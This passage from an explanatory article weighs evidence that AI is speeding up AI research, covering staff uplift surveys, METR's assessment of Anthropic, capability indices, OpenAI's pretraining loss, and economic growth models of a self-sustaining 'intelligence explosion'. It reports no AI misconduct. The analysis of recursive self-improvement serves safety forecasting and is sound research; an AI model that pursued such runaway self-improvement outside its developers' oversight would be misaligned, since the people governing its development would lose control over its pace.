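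Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, during the period when METR's trial found a slowdown. The trial involved different people, but the contrast is a reason to distrust the more recent answers too. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

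Anthropic's figures for its own staff are higher and have risen quickly. A forum post by wunan quotes a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to METR, the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6 covered only 16 people. METR objected to the small sample, the framing, the coarse answer options, and Anthropic's counting of one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the model could not automate research.

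In a larger poll in March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without any AI, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the model. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. But respondents still had to imagine working without AI, which many of them had not done for a year or more. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

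*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the fourfold figure was not believable if taken literally. Read that way, it would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every employee think, talk, read and code at four times normal speed, without AI. Redwood estimated that this would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a danger threshold. But Anthropic said it was well short of that threshold and would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed to reach it. Redwood's own low-confidence guess was an uplift of 1.55.

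The strict reading is also only one of several. Staff might have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that the company would need four times as many people to replace it. Neither would be as valuable as everyone working four times as fast, because extra people have to coordinate and some of last week's work was worth doing only because AI made it easy. Redwood's criticism of the question is convincing, but Redwood's own low guess now looks less well supported. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic was well above that. For the spring of 2026, an uplift of around 2 to 2.5 seems more likely than either 1.55 or 4, though the evidence is too weak to rule out either.

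Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. She finds this plausible because it is close to her own very uncertain estimate of the uplift needed to double progress. She compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

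A factor of 12 is a very strong claim if it refers to the work people did before. By Amdahl's law, agents would have to take over at least

1 − 1/12 ≈ 92%

of that work even if they did their part instantly, and a larger share if they took any time at all. In August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own index, but led only about 26% of it. Newer models may have raised both shares since. Still, the 12 is easier to believe as a measure of how much faster staff complete the tasks they now choose to do, and in that case the increase in the value of their research could be far smaller.

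## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Even a large uplift for researchers does not show that a company's models are improving faster. To find out, researchers have to measure the models themselves on a scale that stays useful for years. Most of the evidence comes from capabilities indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score, and from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining.

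### How a capabilities index works

Because any single benchmark soon saturates, an index puts many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which describes a similar index for mathematics, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

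P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Not every model has to take every test, because a few shared tests are enough to link the other tests. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

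Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Only a few results link it to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and divides their slopes:

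A = (points gained per year after the break) / (points gained per year before it)

If A is 2, models now gain as much in one year as they used to gain in two. This does not mean that the new models are twice as capable, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by the same number would leave A unchanged, but stretching only the upper end of the scale would raise it. The newest models score at the upper end, where the spacing depends partly on assumptions about how difficult the hardest tasks are.

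Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to agents doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. The fourth measure, based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The change on the other three came with reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Agents were of little use to researchers in 2024, so they can hardly have caused this earlier change.

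### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study of acceleration inside a company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

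The data included scores for models that Anthropic has never released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date each model by the day it became available to most of the company's employees. A model can help with research for months before the public sees it, so release dates alone are a misleading measure of the pace of progress. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

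METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

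The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a slight acceleration from a near tripling.

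METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its progress before October 2025 was faster than it seemed and the true acceleration is smaller. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores distort the comparison and 1.9 may be the better estimate. A simpler possibility, also consistent with the lower figure, is that Anthropic was behind and caught up. A company can catch up quickly by using ideas that others have already tried, even if the field as a whole isn't moving any faster.

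Part of the rise could also be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. By Anthropic's calculation, it scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. If faster research had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 should have gained more from it, so in the spring Mythos Preview's larger size was the more natural explanation.

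According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a jump at Mythos Preview and no other change, but the internal models don't fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay replotted METR's data in a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit well. That would still be a clear acceleration, but well short of a doubling.

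### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra progress, and progress is twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make progress

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would be without AI. METR describes the 80% as a subjective and very uncertain estimate, and it thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025.

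Only some of the reasons are public. METR is confident that training compute has not grown faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI, so there was no shared company view for METR to adopt.

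Anthropic redacted the stronger evidence from the published version. Bot Mutiny lists the redactions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That may well be true, since estimates of algorithmic progress would interest any competitor. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the details secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish.

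METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Neither fact gives much reason to think that METR exaggerated the acceleration, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would probably have reported a smaller one, closer to what the company had told the public in August.

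So far the effect seems to come mainly from AI helping people. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. METR's conclusion fits the outside tests of research agents, and it means a large acceleration doesn't require full automation.

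### Anthropic's August report and the twofold threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

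METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report's "not yet" may have been literally true. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the factor of 2 as a comparison with the same work without AI, and METR's central estimates for October put that factor at about 1.7. But a reader who saw only "not yet" would not have guessed that Anthropic thought it plausible that it had already passed 2.

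*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A saturated test can no longer show that a model is incapable of something.

The factor of 2 matters because of Anthropic's scaling policy, the company's rules on what precautions its models require. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

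In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Her reading is reasonable, but the policy and METR use different baselines. METR compared the past year with an earlier average, and warned that this earlier period might have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate. If that was 20% above the average METR used, a measured doubling would count as

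2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

under the policy. On the other hand, the policy also counts an acceleration that Anthropic merely expects, so the company could meet the threshold before the scores show a doubling.

The measurements are too uncertain for anyone to say exactly when a company crosses such a threshold. With estimates of the speedup ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, a company could have crossed it months ago or still be far from it. OpenAI's threshold is further away, because it requires progress five times as fast as in 2024.

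### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two and a half weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published evidence of a different kind. A base model, meaning one that has finished pretraining but has had no further training, reads text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that this measures prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how closely the two still go together.

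OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises by about 2% a year (for example from 50% to 51%). At the new rate, it rises by about 17% (from 50% to more than 58%). They also note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes more compute than the last.

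The loss's big advantage over an index is that it doesn't saturate in the same way or depend on anyone's choice of benchmarks. The factor of seven still needs a lot of caution, mainly because the line before the break is so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. Dividing the new rate by an old rate close to zero gives a large ratio even if the new rate is ordinary.

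The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements people had found in the meantime, and then used the extra compute it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but says it is the hypothesis other explanations have to beat.

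At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By a rough calculation, two years of delayed progress plus nine ordinary months at the old rate would explain only about half of that drop. But the old rate understates normal progress because it includes the stalled years. If normal progress were twice as fast, the delay could explain the whole drop. The publicly available data therefore fit gw's account about as well as they fit a real acceleration.

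The set of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper. And since the test consists of code, a model can do better on it just because its training data included more code. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and these problems would have to be large to account for all of a change this size.

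Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has become less definite about the factor and now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this weaker contrast if a stall at OpenAI produced much of OpenAI's apparent acceleration. The apparent acceleration at Anthropic also suggests that something more general than a recovery at one company is going on, although the two companies use different data and their numbers cannot be compared directly.

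### Why the two kinds of measure disagree

METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capabilities index, although a break would be expected if pretraining had really begun to improve several times faster then. In a short note on 5 December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis that could explain this. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason for longer before answering, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from longer reasoning until 2025 and mainly from pretraining in 2026, a capabilities index could have risen steadily throughout.

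OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). On the ECI's scale, that 22-point gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't change the base model's loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about his company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss could therefore come with a much smaller change in what the finished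 models can do.

### Could more compute explain it?

Companies spend far more on chips every year, so more compute may seem the obvious explanation for faster progress. But compute has been growing for a long time, and steady growth would produce a steady slope. Only faster *growth* in compute could make the slope steeper. If C is training compute and M is the product of all the compute multipliers, effective compute is C × M, and

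growth of ln(C × M) = growth of ln C + growth of ln M

Suppose that training compute triples each year and that better methods are worth another factor of five. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a capabilities index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its slope requires growth of 15², or 225-fold. With compute still tripling, better methods would have to contribute a factor of 75 a year instead of 5, so on a logarithmic scale they would have to improve

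ln 75 / ln 5 ≈ 2.7

times as fast. The 3 and the 5 are only examples, but Cotra arrives at a similar range of 2.5 to 3. The speedup in the researchers' own work would have to be larger still, because new methods also depend on compute for experiments.

For Anthropic, the best evidence on this question is METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster. METR's staff saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as on compute. An outside post, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more compute than the trend implied, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. The post acknowledged that it could not find reliable estimates for recent models.

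Kaplan has since written that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Mythos Preview may be an exception. He attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with this because researchers need a lot of compute to test new methods even when the final training run is fairly small.

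Kaplan's account makes it less likely that bigger training runs explain the acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. People were finding better algorithms long before agents could help much, and his account covers those years too. It does imply that any speedup in the search for better methods would have a large effect on the models.

The question remains open for OpenAI, which has not published the numbers needed to answer it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of time on the horizontal axis. New models on the old curve would mean that OpenAI had only trained larger models, while new models below it would mean that its methods had improved.

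### Reinforcement learning, tuning and saturation

Scaling up reinforcement learning could make progress look faster for a while even if research does not speed up. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of its training compute gets ten times as much of it, while its total bill grows by only about a tenth. It can repeat this only a few times. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that the rapid growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of spending. By November 2026, the doubling time of 3.6 months still implied tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

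Reinforcement learning is a good explanation for the acceleration that began in 2024, and it probably contributed to Anthropic's gains in late 2025. It is a worse explanation for what happened in 2026. Reinforcement learning cannot directly improve OpenAI's loss, and METR would have seen a sudden increase in the compute Anthropic spent on it. Better reinforcement learning methods could still have contributed, but finding them is AI research, and agents may have helped with it.

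The benchmarks may also overstate the improvement. Most of the tests in the AECI are internal, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to them than to outside tests. METR suggests almost the opposite, that other companies tune more. Scores that a company collects on its own tests cannot settle either suggestion. Even without deliberate tuning, companies concentrate on skills that are easy to score, so AI may have improved more slowly at work that is harder to grade. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found was mostly in programming and mathematics, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for a similar reason.

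Saturation adds error in both directions. For a question with a = 1, the formula above can be rearranged to give

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

A rise in P from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the estimated ability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A few lucky answers near the top can therefore make a model look much better than it is. But if 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model would score about 98%, and the index would not measure any further progress. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest scores, which matter most for the slope, are also the least reliable.

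None of these explanations seems to account for the whole acceleration at Anthropic. Together they could reduce the factor of 1.9 considerably, and the analyses that gave 1.1 and 1.4 show that small changes might be enough. METR nevertheless kept its estimate of about 2 after seeing the redacted evidence. Its staff disagreed on some points and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes their conclusion more credible.

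### When the acceleration began

Timing is another test of whether AI is the cause. If agents caused the speedup, it should have started only after they became useful, and with some delay, because a new idea has to go through experiments and a training run before it improves a finished model.

The first part of the acceleration seems to have come too early for agents to have contributed much. Anthropic's slope changed around October 2025, but the company must have developed that autumn's models largely in the spring and summer, when METR's trial of early-2025 tools found that AI slowed experienced developers down. At OpenAI, the loss began to fall faster with models from February and March 2026, but in January its median researcher still used coding agents only modestly.

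METR's account allows for this, since it attributes much of the change in late 2025 to other factors and most of the current pace to AI. One cause would then have taken over from another while the slope stayed roughly the same. That could easily have happened, because the models since October 2025 are too few to show small changes in slope, and the use of agents grew enormously during 2026. But the original causes, such as hiring and better reinforcement learning, may still account for more of the current pace than METR thinks. The most useful evidence for deciding between these two explanations is probably in the part of the assessment that Anthropic redacted.

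OpenAI seems to expect the largest effects in the future. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica. Such a burst would be much harder to explain as a recovery from a slow period if it appeared in both the loss and the capabilities indices while compute kept growing at its usual rate. For 2026, the public evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, but it is weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

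## Could faster AI research feed on itself?

If AI is speeding up AI research, better models should arrive sooner and then speed up work on the next ones. The acceleration could keep growing even if a company bought no more chips. It could also fade, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work.

Economists use a model that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for research in general to compare these two effects. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where capabilities reach infinity in finite time, would also require that the acceleration never run into a limit.

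### A growth model of AI research

In a slightly simplified form, the model is

g = k × L^a × E^(1−a) / M^b

Here M is the product of all compute multipliers so far, and g is the rate at which M grows. L is research labour, human or AI, and E is compute for experiments. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute. The number b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant. If b is 1, each doubling of M halves the growth rate that the same researchers and chips can achieve.

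As long as only people do research, progress slows unless companies keep hiring and buying chips. Economists have found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress requires more and more research.

AI adds a loop, because better methods produce better models, which then do more of the research. Suppose that a 1% rise in M brings n% more research labour, so that L is proportional to M^n. With E fixed, the growth rate becomes

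g = constant × M^(an − b)

Progress therefore speeds up without more hardware if *an* is greater than *b*. If *an* is smaller, progress gradually slows, even though AI is helping. If the two are equal, *M* grows at a steady rate.

With a = ½ and b = 1, n must be greater than 2, so each doubling of M must more than quadruple labour. Handing all research to AI would not guarantee this. If doubling M only halved the cost of running the same AI researcher, a company could run twice as many copies, and n would be 1. The copies would also have to become much better at research. I. J. Good left this condition out of his argument for an intelligence explosion.

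### How strong the loop is now

The value of b can be estimated from the past. If M and research effort both grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty, so

b = (growth rate of research effort) / (growth rate of M)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, which makes b equal to 1.

To estimate the other side of the condition, they measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among past models, the index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute, or 6.5 points per unit on a natural logarithmic scale. If each point adds a fraction x to research effort, then an = 6.5x, and the acceleration sustains itself if

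x > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15% over what Opus 4.7 made possible.

The actual gain per point seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. If researchers now get four times as much done, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the average gain per point is

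ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9%. Even this is probably too high, since staff may have overestimated their gains, and AI speeds up labour but doesn't add compute. If labour counts for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles the effort, and the gain per point is about 4%.

The threshold of 15% is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues took the threefold growth in M from a study of pretraining. They also cite Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which puts the improvement across all stages of training at about tenfold a year. If the same growth in effort produced tenfold progress, b would be ln 3 / ln 10 ≈ 0.48, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than before,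 each improvement now takes more effort, and the threshold is higher.

The gain per point is probably also rising. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 made hardly any difference to researchers, while GPT-5 helped them far more than GPT-4 did. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the effect of the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. Two of them write in a note for METR that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

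### Temporary and narrow acceleration

The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. If agents improve only some parts of training, the other parts account for more and more of the cost. Some parts also have a limit. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can only become twice as fast, however many agents work on it, while training methods might not be near such a limit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until agents have used up the gains they can find, then slows until they learn to improve something else.

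An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires only the skills that help with AI research, such as optimising code, and these may improve quickly while models get better at law or medicine at the old rate. Most of the economy would then change little. Some gains would probably still spread to other fields, because an agent trying to raise its score on a narrow task might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

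In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue, which companies spend on chips and data to produce better models. This loop does not meet the strict condition of no new hardware, but it can relieve the shortage of compute. It is already running, though much of the spending comes from investors who expect future returns. It also depends on people outside the companies. Local opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

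### How much labour a doubling takes

The day after METR's assessment, Cotra published a different calculation based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. It starts from the speed of progress and works back to the researchers.

Effective compute grows partly because companies use more training compute and partly because their methods improve. If methods supply a share s of the growth, and training compute grows no faster than before, then making total growth G times as fast requires methods to improve

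(G − (1 − s)) / s

times as fast. With illustrative values of s = 0.6 and G = 2, this is

(2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7

In the growth model, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to L^a, where L is labour. If labour and experiment compute count equally, a is ½, so making methods improve 2.7 times as fast requires about 7 times as much labour (2.7 squared). Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times. A fourfold increase in labour makes methods improve twice as fast and total progress 1.6 times as fast, which is close to the 1.75 times that Redwood Research estimated for the same increase.

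The result depends most on a, the weight of labour. Labour has to grow about fourfold if a is 0.7, about 16-fold if a is 0.35, and more than 3,000-fold if a is 0.12. Kwa used a range of 0.12 to 0.35 in a forecast for METR in February 2026. If a is that low, AI can hardly have caused most of a doubling, so either labour has a larger weight than Kwa assumed or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

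The result also depends on the starting estimate of a doubling. METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI, enough to make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. With G = 1.7, methods have to improve about 2.2 times as fast, which requires a little under 5 times the labour instead of 7 times.

Cotra then accounts for improvements getting harder to find. When methods improve faster, the easy improvements run out faster, while hiring continues at about its old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that it may have to be about 10 by now, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

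Under the growth model, this requirement is severe. If research effort used to triple every year, and methods now improve 2.7 times as fast, effort has to grow about 19-fold a year (3^2.7) to sustain this. Since experiment compute is growing as before, labour has to make up the whole difference. The uplift would have to rise from 7 to 10 in about five weeks and keep growing at that rate. An uplift of 10 therefore fits an AI-driven doubling that is very recent, but not one that has lasted a year. METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025 is consistent with this.

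### Whether labour can replace compute

The growth model assumes that more labour always helps, even with a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the opposite view as one of the strongest objections to a self-feeding acceleration. Even a thousand brilliant researchers would have to test their ideas, and beyond some point extra researchers may just be waiting for chips.

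How much this matters depends on how well labour and compute can substitute for each other. Researchers with too little compute can think harder about which experiment to run, or learn from a small model what they would otherwise test on a large one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work, applies equally to labour and compute. If labour and compute have equal weight, research effort is

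R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 (the growth model above) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the research effort. If σ is below 1, progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if improvements became easier to find over time, which few people expect.

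Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured this response with

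ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. They got σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute very good substitutes.

They then changed one assumption and got an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

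The estimates disagree because they measure the input to research differently. The first uses raw compute, which became cheaper. The second uses experiments at close to the size of the company's largest model, and those models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. When people spend a larger share of their budget on something that has become cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else, but if it has become more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

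So the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data cannot settle this. There are only 27 yearly observations, and for research compute Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. The ratio's size does not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would, and could badly distort the second estimate. Companies may also have been unable to buy as many chips as they wanted, in which case their choices are weaker evidence of what they needed.

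Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts on TasteVal with less than half the compute, which is some newer evidence that labour can replace compute. Better judgement about which experiments to run would therefore weaken a compute bottleneck. But TasteVal's experiments were all small, and the improvements that companies need most may show up only in large ones.

Some improvements may also be useful only for training large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found methods improving about 2.5-fold a year for large training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If most improvements are of this kind, a company with fixed hardware would soon have methods it could not use. But researchers may have found such methods because they knew larger training runs were coming, and would otherwise have found different ones.

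An even more pessimistic view is that progress simply follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses growth rates between 2019 and 2025 to derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, and offers limited experimental evidence for this. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later evidence does not fit this view well. The doubling time of the horizon has fallen from seven months to 3.6, while training compute, at least at Anthropic, has not grown any faster.

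OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Agents also use compute, so a company that runs more of them has less left for experiments unless it buys more chips.

### Picking the easy gains

The growth model treats AI as additional labour that can do the same work as people. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the economics paper, and Manish Shetty, both of METR, propose an alternative in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). In their model, agents work alone but can find only some of the improvements. They compare an agent to a cheap robot in an orchard that picks the low apples quickly but cannot reach the high ones, however long it works.

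If h is the share of improvements within an agent's reach, the share that nobody has found yet is

h × e^(−pX − qY) + (1 − h) × e^(−pX)

where X is spending on people and Y spending on agents, and p and q are how quickly each finds improvements for a given amount of money. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so agents alone can never bring the total below 1 − h.

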